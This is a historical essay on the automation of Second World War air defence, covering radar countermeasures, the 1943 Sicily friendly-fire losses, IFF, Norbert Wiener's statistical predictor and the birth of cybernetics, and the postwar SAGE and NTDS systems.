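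German engineers also built attachments for the Würzburg that distinguished bombers from foil by their speed. Foil slows down almost at once and then drifts with the wind. An object approaching a radar changes the frequency of its echo by 2*v* ÷ *λ*, the same expression that gives the ripple in a proximity fuze. A bomber approaching at 100 metres a second shifts the Würzburg's echo by about 370 cycles a second, while foil drifting at 10 metres a second shifts it by about 37. The method works less well in a strong wind, and it fails when a bomber flies across the radar's line of sight, neither approaching nor receding. From late 1943 Allied bombers also carried Carpet, a transmitter that broadcast noise on the Würzburg's frequencies.

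### The transports off Sicily

On the evening of 11 July 1943, the day after the Allies invaded Sicily, 144 American transport aircraft left Tunisia carrying just over 2,000 soldiers, most of them paratroopers, to reinforce the beachhead at Gela. *Airborne Reinforcement*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that 23 aircraft never returned and 37 were badly damaged. The airborne force had 81 dead, 132 wounded and 16 missing. The aircrews' casualties, as reported on 24 July, were 7 dead, 30 wounded and 53 missing. The 16 per cent aircraft loss rate was more than twice the RAF's over Berlin on 31 August.

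A later U.S. Army article reports 33 aircraft shot down and more than 300 paratroopers lost. The official history's detailed count is more convincing. Its casualties for soldiers and aircrew, including the wounded, add up to 319, which may be the source of the article's "more than 300".

Major General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the paratroopers' division, had foreseen the danger. When naval representatives refused in June to promise a safe corridor, he recommended cancelling any later drops unless the navy provided one. On 7 July the navy agreed to hold its fire if the aircraft followed a set route with the last leg over land. The planners chose a corridor two miles wide, at 1,000 feet, above friendly troops. On the morning of the drop, General George Patton ordered his commanders to warn their anti-aircraft units. Ridgway checked six gun crews himself that afternoon and found that one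 had not received the warning.

Patton's message gave the time of the drop as about 11.30 p.m., but the first paratroopers jumped at 10.40, five minutes ahead of schedule. The two times may come from different clocks, or 11.30 may have been a loose estimate. If the gunners took it literally, the aircraft arrived 50 minutes before they expected them.

The transports also arrived just after an enemy raid. German and Italian aircraft had attacked the beaches and ships all day, and a heavy attack that began at about 9.50 p.m. lasted roughly an hour. The first transports dropped their men without being fired on. Then a single machine gun opened fire, and within minutes guns all along the beachhead and offshore joined in. Formations broke up, and some pilots escaped by flying low over the ships and out to sea. The destroyer *Beatty* fired on one aircraft for five seconds after it had crashed in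 the water.

Some of the paratroopers had the same problem on the ground. When American troops shot at a chaplain, he shouted the password, but they fired harder, apparently because their unit had a different one.

The commanders disagreed about the cause. Lieutenant General Carl Spaatz, an American air commander, blamed the failure to restrict the guns firmly while the aircraft were passing. Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder thought the whole plan unsound because it sent transports along 35 miles of active front, and he called anti-aircraft fire at night "infectious". Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the naval commander, defended the gunners. He argued that ships had to fire at once on any aircraft that approached at night, so the fault lay with the route or the navigation.

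Cunningham's defence is the weakest of the three. The transports flew low and continuously flashed amber recognition lights. The destroyer *Jeffers* reportedly held its fire because its gun crews had trained intensively in recognising aircraft, so identification by eye was sometimes possible. Spaatz and Tedder were probably both right, since a firm order to hold fire would have helped only if it had reached every gun on a long front.

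Automation had little to do with the disaster. The only weapons the history identifies are machine guns, including some on tanks, and 20 mm guns, all of which crews normally aimed by eye. Directors may have pointed some of the ships' heavier guns, but people chose to fire them. Cunningham's rule took a judgment away from the gunners, but it was a standing order, like a barrage plan.

### Asking an aircraft to identify itself

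Radar made identification more urgent because it showed aircraft that nobody could see, and friendly and enemy echoes looked alike. To tell them apart, the Allies used a radio system called IFF, for "identification, friend or foe". *General IFF Principles*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's *Radar Operator's Manual* (1944), explains the Mark III, the version then in general use.

The radar operator pressed a switch, and a transmitter beside the radar sent out a pulse. A transponder, a small radio set in each friendly aircraft, received the pulse and automatically sent back a stronger one, which appeared just below the aircraft's echo on the operator's screen. The transponder swept through the whole band every three seconds so that it could respond to transmitters on different frequencies. Its replies could be narrow, wide or blank, and four in a row made a code. An experienced operator needed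 about 24 seconds to read the code, during which an aircraft flying at 300 miles per hour would travel two miles.

The system could confirm that an aircraft was friendly, but it had no way to detect an enemy. Silence might mean that the transponder had broken down, that the crew had forgotten to switch it on or that part of the aircraft was blocking the signal. The U.S. Navy reckoned that only about 80 per cent of transponders worked correctly all the time. If one friendly aircraft in five fails to answer, and no enemy answers, then

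share of silent aircraft that are hostile = *H* ÷ (*H* + 0.2 × *F*),

where *H* is the number of hostile aircraft and *F* the number of friendly ones. With 100 enemy aircraft and ten friendly ones in the area, 98 per cent of the silent ones are hostile. With ten enemy aircraft and 100 friendly ones, only a third are. Silence was therefore least useful as evidence when the Allies controlled the sky. *IFF*, a section of a wartime American radar catalogue, advises that an aircraft that does not reply is merely "unidentified" until there is other evidence against it.

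A reply could also mislead. German and Japanese engineers built sets that imitated the transponder. The interrogating beam was so wide that a friendly aircraft's reply could appear beside the echo of an enemy at the same distance. A large formation produced so many overlapping replies that nobody could read the codes.

Of all the steps given to machines, identification was the one they performed worst, partly because the consequences of an error were so serious. A transponder that did not reply could get a friendly crew killed, whereas a dud proximity fuze wasted only one shell.

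The navy's manual attributes the shooting down of troop-carrying aircraft in the Mediterranean, probably at Sicily, to "some IFF failure". Transponder failures were probably not the main cause there. Machine gunners had no screen to show a transponder's reply, and 144 transports flying together would have filled any operator's screen with overlapping signals.

### Rules for guns and aircraft

Commanders filled the gap with procedure. They could keep friendly aircraft out of an area so that gunners could treat anything inside it as hostile, as Hill did on the English coast in 1944, or they could order the guns to hold fire in a particular corridor for a set time. Under either rule, gunners went by where an aircraft was and when, which was simpler than working out whose it was. The known risks were that friendly pilots might stray into the closed area and be shot at, and that enemy aircraft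 might get through the corridor.

The rules for north-west Europe, which Allied headquarters issued in March 1944, drew on experience in North Africa and at the Salerno landings in Italy. Brucker records that air force controllers could temporarily restrict anti-aircraft fire when nobody could identify approaching aircraft, but could not silence the guns in Inner Artillery Zones, which covered the most vital places. American armies often put their anti-aircraft operations room and the air force's control centre side by side, or in the same room. Officers there compared reports of aircraft movements, then alerted the gunners or restricted their fire. They usually agreed, so the controllers seldom had to use their formal authority.

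Brucker thought the arrangement had reduced losses of friendly aircraft in North Africa, though he gave no figures and noted that controllers occasionally misused their power. He was arguing for keeping the guns under army command, so he had a reason to praise a system based on cooperation. The system was better than the plan for Sicily because someone could change the orders to the guns while aircraft were in the air. Patton's warning had gone out more than 13 hours before the drop, and nobody could call off the firing once it started.

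## Norbert Wiener's predictor and the origins of cybernetics

Machines were bad at identifying whose aircraft they were tracking and at predicting the path of a pilot who changed course. Sperry's predictors and the M-9 calculated aim on the assumption that the pilot would fly straight. Between December 1940 and January 1943, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to replace that assumption with statistics on how aircraft moved. Their predictor never directed a gun, but the work led Wiener to think of gunners, pilots and machines as the same kind of feedback system, an idea that became the core of cybernetics.

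### Why the first design overshot

In the autumn of 1940 Wiener, who taught mathematics at MIT, suggested using the mathematics of communication circuits to design servomechanisms. He soon moved on to prediction and, with Samuel Caldwell's help, simulated a predicting circuit on MIT's differential analyzer. The NDRC gave him a contract on 1 December, and Bigelow, who had worked for Sperry and IBM, joined him. This contract and a later one for writing up the theory cost just over $30,000, less than a third of 1 per cent of wartime spending by the committee's fire control group.

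The circuit was a chain of similar stages, and adding stages made it forecast a smooth curve more accurately. But when the simulated aircraft switched from one straight line to another, the forecast overshot enormously, and each added stage made the overshoot much worse. With only a few stages, the circuit was stable but predicted very little. Wiener described the problem as a compromise between accuracy and stability in his final report, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942). He later compared it to the uncertainty principle in physics, which limits how precisely anyone can measure both a particle's position and its momentum.

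### Forecasting from past motion

The best compromise depends on how aircraft usually move. A predictor can safely respond to small changes in the data if aircraft seldom turn, but it should respond less if they swerve constantly. Wiener and Bigelow therefore used statistics on earlier motion to design their second predictor.

Let *x*(*t*) be the aircraft's distance to one side of a straight course at time *t*. The predictor forecasts this distance *α* seconds ahead, where *α* is the shell's time of flight, by adding up past values with different weights:

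forecast of *x*(*t* + *α*) = ∫₀^∞ *h*(*τ*) *x*(*t* − *τ*) d*τ*.

Here *τ* is the age of a reading in seconds, and *h*(*τ*) is the weight the predictor gives to a reading of that age. The integral sums the weighted readings from the present (*τ* = 0) back into the indefinite past. Engineers call a circuit that does this a filter. The task is to choose the weights *h* that minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the true value.

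The solution needs one statistic, the autocorrelation *R*(*s*), which is the average of the product *x*(*t*)*x*(*t* + *s*) over the whole record. It is large if a departure from the course usually persists for *s* seconds, and close to zero if the aircraft's position now cannot be used to predict its position *s* seconds later.

With the best weights, the forecast's error has no correlation with any past reading. If it did, the predictor could use that reading to reduce the error further. Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, gives this condition in a general form. When the readings contain no tracking errors, it becomes

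∫₀^∞ *h*(*τ*) *R*(*u* − *τ*) d*τ* = *R*(*u* + *α*) for every *u* ≥ 0,

where *u* is the age of the past reading being checked. The equation is hard to solve because it has to hold only for past readings, which rules out the simplest methods. Wiener and the mathematician Eberhard Hopf had solved equations of this type about ten years earlier. If there are tracking errors unrelated to the aircraft's motion, the *R* on the left becomes the autocorrelation of the imperfect readings. The same calculation then also determines how much to smooth the data.

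The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had independently worked on a closely related problem. Wiener acknowledged in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory* that Kolmogorov's first paper preceded the start of his own work by about a year. According to Kailath, Kolmogorov paid little attention to explicit formulas for the predictor, which Wiener needed because he wanted to build one.

An invented example shows how quickly such forecasts lose their value. Suppose that departures from the straight course are typically 100 yards and that their correlation decays as exp(−*s*/10), falling to 37 per cent after ten seconds. The best forecast, found by solving the equation, is then the latest departure multiplied by exp(−*α*/10). It leaves a share of 1 − exp(−2*α*/10) of the variance (the average squared departure) unexplained.

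| Seconds ahead | Share of the present departure in the forecast | Variance left unexplained | Typical error (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 33% | 57 |
| 5 | 61% | 63% | 80 |
| 10 | 37% | 86% | 93 |
| 20 | 14% | 98% | 99 |

A predictor that ignored the departures and aimed at the straight course would typically miss by 100 yards. The statistical method nearly halves that error for predictions two seconds ahead, but reduces it by only one yard for predictions 20 seconds ahead.

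### The demonstration and the test on real flights

Bigelow built an apparatus to produce curves resembling an aircraft's track. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow designed the control to set the second spot's speed instead of its position and to give the operator's hand a misleading feel, so nobody could follow accurately. A circuit used the statistics of earlier runs to forecast the gap between the two spots.

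Warren Weaver and his colleagues saw Wiener's predictor in July 1942. George Stibitz, who operated it, felt as though it was reading his mind. Weaver was impressed too, but he wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison explains that Wiener never got it to predict more than a couple of seconds ahead, far short of a heavy shell's time of flight.

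Wiener and Bigelow toured military bases and laboratories to get data on real flights. They set off without an itinerary or authorisation. Weaver soon began receiving telegrams asking where they were, and wrote that the episode belonged under "innocents abroad". At Camp Davis in North Carolina, the army's antiaircraft board gave them tracking records of two roughly straight and level flights, known as courses 303 and 304.

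Wiener compared his method with the much simpler one that Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories had used in the T-15. Bode's method extended a straight line from a remembered position through the present one. If the remembered position was ten seconds old, the forecast for 20 seconds ahead was the present position plus twice the movement over those ten seconds. Wiener's theory assumed an indefinitely long record, but gunners had to fire soon after they began tracking, so he also limited his first version to ten seconds of past data.

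Wiener counted a forecast as a hit if it came within 40 yards of the aircraft's true position. In January 1943 he tried a second version, which used a longer record to correct the sideways error in Bode's forecast. The hit counts in the table are comparable only within each row, because the calculations differed between the two months.

| Calculation | Course | Hits, Bode's method with a ten-second memory | Hits, Wiener's method |
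|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | 303 | 41 | 43 |
| December 1942 | 304 | 53 | 48 |
| January 1943 | 303 | 22 | 23 |
| January 1943 | 304 | 55 | 49 |

Wiener's method did slightly better than Bode's on course 303 and worse on course 304. He had worked out his weights from course 303 in December, so course 304 was the fairer test. In the January results, Bode's method did much worse if the remembered position stayed fixed at the start of the run, scoring only six hits on course 303 and 35 on course 304. Wiener advised against this version, and also against letting an operator choose the remembered position, which he thought gave "too much freedom of judgement".

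Part of the trouble was that squared error is a poor measure of anti-aircraft fire. Suppose one predictor misses by 30, 30 and 300 yards, and another misses by 100 yards each time. The first scores two hits and the second none, but the first's mean squared error is about three times as large. On course 304, Wiener's method seemed to have a slightly smaller mean squared error than Bode's, but it scored fewer hits.

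Wiener knew about this fault. He wrote that a shell bursting more than 100 yards from an aircraft was as useless as one bursting a mile away. The NDRC's fire control division added a note calling this too strong. The division cited a calculation for widely scattered British 3.7-inch shells in which about a fifth of the damaging rounds burst more than 400 feet from the target. Wiener had no manageable method for maximising hits directly, so he minimised squared error instead.

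Wiener considered three explanations for the poor result: bad tracking, the ten-second limit, and the aircraft's chance to change its motion while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that the last mattered most, and he was probably right, because the January version, which had no ten-second limit, did no better against Bode's method. His method did not solve the problem of evasive pilots. He told Weaver that above about 10,000 feet, a pilot who deliberately dodged would turn too much during the shell's flight for any prediction to be worthwhile.

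Wiener concluded that existing predictors were much closer to the best performance possible "by any imaginable apparatus" than he had expected. Two test flights could not support such a broad claim, and he admitted that designing a predictor properly would take records of tens or even hundreds of flights. He was on firmer ground in advising that work on long-range predictors concentrate on making them quicker to produce and simpler to use. The army bought the M-9 partly for the same reasons.

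In November 1942 Bigelow told Weaver that the method had no practical use in fire control at that time, and that he doubted Wiener would bring himself to admit it. Three weeks later Wiener admitted it in writing. The project ended in January 1943. Weaver still valued the theory, and in 1944 he predicted that work on smoothing data would be among the fire control group's outstanding contributions.

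### Studying the operators

When Wiener toured the laboratories in 1942, the NDRC was already paying several of them to study gun crews. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer who had published on servomechanism theory before the war, visited the army's antiaircraft research facilities. He wrote to Weaver that engineers needed to know how a human being behaved "as a servo", because the operator affected the performance of the whole system. He suggested measuring how people responded to movements of different frequencies, and how much they differed from one another.

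The psychologist Samuel Fernberger ran a research programme on these questions. Researchers at the Foxboro Company measured how friction, inertia and gear ratios affected hand and foot controls. At Iowa State College, the computer pioneer John Atanasoff tested whether small knobs turned with the fingers allowed finer control than handwheels. Others examined the effects of practice, exercise, loud noises, electric shocks and drugs.

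In one experiment, the NDRC tried to predict who would break down in battle. It brought five British seamen who had operated fire control equipment to a laboratory in Virginia. Two of them had broken down in combat off Crete. Without knowing which two, researchers gave the men psychiatric interviews, inkblot tests, eye examinations and electric shocks, but could not identify the pair. Engineers tested motors by applying a known input and measuring the response, and this method worked for a man turning a handwheel but not for predicting whether he would break down in combat.

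E. B. Ferrell of Bell Telephone Laboratories carried the comparison of people with machines furthest. In a memorandum of May 1942, he treated a person tracking an aircraft with a telescope and handwheel as a feedback loop, and analysed it with the kind of graphs engineers used for electrical circuits. The graphs showed how a correction that arrived out of step could make the tracking jerky.

### From gunners to a theory of purpose

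Wiener began writing about the operator as part of a feedback loop in the spring of 1942. In *Cybernetics*, he explained that most fire control systems still included someone pointing a telescope or gun, so a designer needed a mathematical description of that person. The designer also needed to know how the pilot of the target aircraft would behave.

Wiener and Bigelow came to think that feedback was essential to voluntary movement. A person decides to pick up a pencil but does not consciously choose which muscles to contract. Sight and sensations from the arm guide the movement by continually indicating how far the hand still has to go. If so, faulty feedback should sometimes make a person overshoot and oscillate, as a badly designed servomechanism does. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether any illness had this effect. He immediately named purpose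 tremor, a condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) appeared in January 1943, the month the predictor project ended, but never mentioned anti-aircraft guns. It proposed studying people, animals and machines in the same way, by comparing what goes into them with what comes out and ignoring how they work inside. The paper called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By this definition, a torpedo that sought its target was purposeful. A clock was not, because its movement has no final state to reach, and neither was a gun, because people can fire it at random.

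Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by its use of feedback. A snake may strike at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement, so it acts without feedback during the strike. Behaviour with continuous feedback could also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards the place where a mouse will be. They called the cat's chase first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target was second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. An anti-aircraft predictor likewise has to predict the paths of both the aircraft and the shell.

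They also suggested that the main function of the cerebellum was to control feedback in purposeful movement. Their evidence was the resemblance between an oscillating machine and a patient whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The resemblance was a good reason to investigate the idea but did not prove it, and Wiener later described the article as a programme for experiments.

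Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers the article central to the founding of the field. In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton, where they found they could already use many of each other's ideas. The group had no name for the subject until 1947, when they chose "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman, partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best-developed feedback devices. Wiener's 1948 book made the name widely known. In it, he argued that control and communication were inseparable because both depended on messages, whether electrical, mechanical or nervous.

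### Did the idea begin with the enemy pilot?

Galison argues that Wiener's model of an enemy became a model of people in general. Gunners could only observe how a German aircraft moved, and it made no difference to them whether a swerve came from the pilot's habits, the aircraft's design or a gust of wind. Wiener therefore treated the pilot and aircraft as a single machine. He then analysed the Allied gunner in the same way, and later human intention and other mental processes. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave him a list of 14 psychological functions to reproduce with circuits.

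The dates of the engineers' work are evidence against this account of where the idea began. Hazen described the operator as a servomechanism about a year before Wiener wrote about the idea, and he had American gun crews in mind. Ferrell's analysis was also about the person tracking the aircraft. Engineers who wanted steadier tracking had enough reason to study their own operators this way without first imagining an enemy.

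Najafi and Galison also describe the predictor as starting each run with no data and learning a particular pilot's habits, but Wiener's report describes something more limited. In the December test, he calculated the weights from one flight and applied them unchanged to another. In the demonstration, the circuit's settings came from earlier runs. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that engineers could build a machine that gathered its own statistics and adjusted itself, but he did not claim to have built one.

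Galison's argument is more persuasive about Wiener's own path from gunnery to a general theory of behaviour. Hazen and Ferrell wanted to improve fire control, while Wiener applied the same reasoning to nervous disease and to purpose. He was also free to publish after his military contracts ended, when most of the engineers were still bound by secrecy. This probably helped him become known as the originator of ideas that many of them shared. He added to that impression by rarely citing them. In *Cybernetics* he traced the theory of feedback to an 1868 paper by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and cited a recent textbook, but did not mention Hazen's work.

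### Taylor's objection

In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that the 1943 definition of purpose was so broad that it excluded nothing and no longer matched what people meant by the word. He gave the examples of a clock that runs for years and breaks down exactly at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a brick that falls off a building and kills a passerby. Each reaches a definite final state in relation to something else, as the definition required, but nobody would say either had a purpose. Taylor also asked whether adding a lead weight to a roulette wheel would make it purposeful.

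Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. According to Najafi and Galison, they accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but distinguished it from guided missiles and predictors because it was passive. They also maintained that people, as objects of scientific study, were no different from machines.

Their original article had a better answer to the brick, since it held that all purposeful behaviour might require feedback from the goal. A homing torpedo turns when a ship does, but a falling brick does not correct its path when the pedestrian steps aside. They gave up much of this advantage when they accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful, because the wheel receives no such feedback. The wheel's behaviour is also not active, as their own scheme required of purposeful behaviour.

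Feedback is therefore a useful test of whether a machine is pursuing a target. It does not answer Taylor's other complaint, that people usually mean more than this by "purpose". Someone who intends to do something normally has an idea of what they want and why, and the torpedo that chased HMS *Biter* had no such idea.

### Wiener's refusal and his warning

During the war, Wiener proposed filling anti-aircraft shells with flammable gas and suggested ways to set fire to enemy forests and crops. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed his attitude toward weapons work. When a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of Wiener's wartime report on prediction, Wiener refused. The Atlantic Monthly printed his letter of refusal as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

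Wiener wrote that the bombings had shown that supplying scientific information was not necessarily innocent, and that scientists who worked on weapons ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least to use it. He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He overstated this, since a guided missile can also attack a bomber. He promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

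Wiener admitted that his refusal was largely symbolic, because the researcher could get the report elsewhere with enough effort. He said he was glad the report was hard to find, but it came out as a book in 1949. He also occasionally consulted for the military until the early 1950s.

His later warning was about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued that, contrary to common belief, building a machine did not guarantee control over it. A machine could act faster than people could understand what it was doing, so their criticism might come too late. Being able to switch it off would help only if its operators knew in time that they should. He compared operators without that knowledge to patients whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies.

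Programs that learned from experience made this more urgent. Some could beat their programmers at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. If people could not interfere with such a machine once it had started, Wiener wrote, they had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody would buy.

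Wiener's own predictor had shown the same problem on a small scale, although he did not mention it in the article. He had wanted more hits but designed the machine to reduce squared error. On course 304, it apparently did so but scored fewer hits than Bode's method. The mistake was easy to find because he could count the hits on a chart before anyone built the machine.

Wiener thought a machine trained to decide when to launch a nuclear attack would be far harder to check. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity might not survive enough of them to provide the data. Its designers would have to train it on war games, and if the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the nation.

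## What the machines took over, how fast, and what happened after 1945

The air-defence machines of the Second World War worked mostly in the middle of the engagement chain. Their jobs were much narrower than the one Wiener warned machines might one day have, deciding when to launch a nuclear attack.

| System | Steps the machine took over | Steps people kept | Time from idea to combat | Testing before adoption | How opponents adapted |
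|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperry's mechanical predictors | Predict | Track, set the fuze, decide to fire | About 5 years to the first army model, in peacetime | Army trials, though wartime tests later found faults in the M-7 | Pilots turned, climbed or scattered under fire |
| British gun-laying radar | Measure the position of unseen aircraft | Follow the echo, plot it, decide to fire | In use by summer 1940 | Crews worked out methods on site | No clear response |
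| SCR-584 and M-9 | Track, predict, aim | Choose the echo, identify, decide to fire, load | Almost 4 years | Army tested the radar first but ordered the director before its tests | Pilots changed course or flew low; V-1s came from new directions |
| Proximity fuze | Time the burst | Identify, decide to fire, load | Under 2½ years | About half of a pilot batch worked; trials against aircraft came after the first orders | None in time |
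| Mark 24 torpedo | Track and steer after release | Identify, decide to attack, choose where to drop | About 1½ years | Bell alone made 192 test runs | None known |
| Mark 14 sight and Mark 51 director | Predict; the Mark 51 also aimed the gun | Track, estimate range, decide to fire | Over 1½ years from first showing to wide use | Navy ordered 12 trial sights, then 2,500 four months later | Suicide pilots kept coming under fire |
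| German Würzburg radar | Measure position | Keep the aerial on target, decide to fire | In service in 1940 | Unclear | Foil strips and radio noise |
| IFF Mark III | Answer a challenge | Send the challenge, read the reply, interpret silence | In general use by 1944 | Unclear | Sets that imitated the reply |
| Wiener's predictor | Predict changes of course | None, as it stayed in the laboratory | Never | Two recorded flights | None |

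### Which steps moved

Machines took over tracking, prediction and the timing of the shell's burst, while people nearly always kept identification and the decision to fire. Engineers could measure a machine's tracking or prediction error against a known flight path, but no instrument of the time could establish which side an aircraft belonged to. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment came closest, though it could only confirm that an aircraft was friendly.

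People still decided whether to fire, but they did not judge every target individually. Whoever fired a proximity-fuzed shell or dropped a homing torpedo accepted the risk to anything else in its path. In Hill's firing zone on the English coast, commanders had made the judgment in advance through a standing order.

The fuze and the torpedo reached combat much sooner than the SCR-584 and M-9. The fuze and torpedo were self-contained and worked with guns and aircraft already in service, whereas the radar and director were bulky, came from separate laboratories and had to work together. The services ordered both the M-9 and the fuze before fully testing them, and both succeeded. This is weak evidence for buying early in general, because the successes are better known than the failures. Most of the fire control radars sponsored by the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance were never used in combat.

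Automation removed some jobs and created others. Motors replaced most of the crew of Sperry's predictor, but radar sets needed operators, repairers and instructors, and warships needed sailors to plot what the radars showed. People still judged the results, though some of that work passed from officers watching the sky to analysts studying records.

### What survived the peace

Gunners did not go back to aiming by handwheel after the war, but American air defence was short of money. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, an official history of the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, records that the bomber and tactical forces had priority for post-war funds. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, the MIT physicist George Valley visited a radar station in 1949 and found equipment brought back from the war and operators with very little training. His visit helped lead to an air-defence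 laboratory at MIT.

In July 1944 the navy asked the Applied Physics Laboratory, which grew out of the proximity-fuze project, for a weapon with a longer range than its guns. The laboratory proposed a guided missile, and after Japan surrendered the navy told it to continue the work urgently. *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a memoir by the retired navy captain Boslaugh, describes how one of the resulting missiles, Terrier, followed the centre of a radar beam locked on the target. Unlike a shell, Terrier could turn when the pilot turned, which greatly reduced the problem that Wiener had failed to solve.

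Ships still tracked air raids with grease pencils and voice radio. In October 1945 Admiral King complained that the display of radar information was so slow and incomplete that crews could handle only a few raids at once. Jet aircraft, almost twice as fast as their wartime predecessors, made this worse. In British exercises in 1948, crews coped with about 12 raids at once, but their organisation broke down with more than 20.

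American exercises in 1950 went badly too. Ships never recorded a quarter of the attackers on their plots, and officers assigned guns or fighters to only about three-quarters of the rest. That left about 56 of every 100 attackers with a weapon assigned to them, so some 44 would have got through even if every weapon had succeeded.

### SAGE

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a committee led by Valley proposed connecting many radars to a central digital computer. The NDRC had considered digital computers for fire control during the war but dropped the work in November 1942. Tracking errors and the scatter of the guns limited accuracy so much that better arithmetic would have added few hits. Combining reports from radars across a region, however, was a task that suited a digital computer.

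MIT was already building a suitable machine, called Whirlwind. Jay Forrester, who had helped remove the lag from powered gun drives in 1941, led the project. In September 1950 a radar sent its readings to Whirlwind by telephone line, and the aircraft appeared on the computer's screen. The air force named the resulting system the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Its first computer went into service in July 1958. That was almost eight years after the demonstration, twice the time the SCR-584 and M-9 had taken to get from idea to combat.

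Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers who worked on SAGE, explain in *Sage* that the computer tracked aircraft, kept an up-to-date picture of the sky and guided interceptors and missiles. The designers left identification and the commitment of weapons to the more than 100 air force personnel in each centre, as matters of tactical judgment. SAGE automated far more calculation and communication than any wartime system, but divided decisions between people and machines in much the same way.

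MIT tested the idea on a small network of radars around Cape Cod. In 1954 staff at Air Defense Command suggested completing the first five centres and testing them for a reasonable period before building the rest. McMullen records that the final plan ruled out extended testing because time was too short. In October 1955, however, the air force's procurement command responded to budget cuts with a schedule that delayed completion by 16 months, so the shortage of time was partly a matter of priorities.

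The air force cut back its SAGE network before it was complete because the threat had changed, not because it wanted to return to plotting by hand. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a history of American air-defence systems, finds that the air force planned 46 centres in 1955 but built only 22, and had shut five by the time the last opened in 1963. The Soviet Union had put its money into missiles, which SAGE could not stop, instead of a large bomber force.

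### The Naval Tactical Data System

The navy addressed its plotting problem with the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which used digital computers to combine radar tracks and share them between ships. Two officers conceived it in 1955, and senior leaders wanted it within five years, although such a project normally took thirteen.

Many officers disliked NTDS. Boslaugh, who worked on the project, recalls that in 1962 some future captains of missile ships came to the project office and declared that no computer would tell them what to do or fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. The project officers assured them that NTDS was an aid to their judgment and would never fire by itself. They did not mention that a captain who refused to use it would probably lose his command.

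Engineers later moved the missile firing key to an NTDS panel, where a person still operated it. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* gives practical reasons for the change, which removed 7,000 pounds of equipment from each ship and reduced the crew needed in battle by two people. It also angered the Bureau of Naval Weapons, which had always controlled that equipment, so some of the resistance was about which part of the navy would be in charge rather than about computers making decisions.

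NTDS proved useful off North Vietnam, where American ships monitored about 100 aircraft at a time and sometimes more than 300. The first cruisers to try this with manual plotting could not keep up, according to Boslaugh's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat*. The cruiser *Chicago* managed it with NTDS in June 1966, eleven years after the system was conceived.

Friendly pilots filed their plans with the ship and checked in when they entered the zone, so its crew could presume that any other aircraft was hostile. The crew still sent a fighter to identify that aircraft before anyone fired, unless it posed an immediate threat. Hill's zone had not included this check because a V-1 crossed the zone in about 90 seconds.

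Even with NTDS, sailors at first had to enter each radar track by hand. A missile frigate had six people for this work, and each could follow about five aircraft accurately, so the ship could follow about 30. From late 1967 a new device challenged aircraft automatically and entered those that gave a friendly reply. This automated the easier part of identification, recognising friendly aircraft that answered, but people still had to decide what to do about any aircraft that did not answer.

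The computers also created a new trade, the data system technician. These technicians were specially trained and could usually repair a fault in about 15 minutes. The system proved reliable, although experts had warned that anything so complicated would fail every few minutes.

### War, rivalry and speed

The Second World War left the United States with laboratories, engineers and a way of organising research that it could use again. Lincoln Laboratory copied the structure of the wartime Radiation Laboratory, and the Whirlwind demonstration used one of the Radiation Laboratory's experimental radar sets. Air defence lost funding after the war despite wartime success, and regained it only after the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War.

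This rivalry did not immediately lead to more automation. By the end of 1950 the government had authorised a network of 75 radar stations that would still rely on manual plotting. The main argument for computers was the speed and number of aircraft that crews expected to face, and the British exercises showed that adding experienced people did not solve the problem.

Nuclear weapons made every bomber that got through far more dangerous. In 1952 a group of about 30 scientists estimated that existing and planned defences would destroy at most 20 per cent of an attacking force, and that a concentrated effort could raise this to 60 to 70 per cent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, thought that a defence stopping 25 per cent was already very capable and that the money would be better spent on American bombers.

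According to McMullen, a Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953 ended opposition to automation within the Eisenhower administration. In October the National Security Council approved air-defence improvements, including automatic data handling, at an estimated cost of $20 billion over five years.

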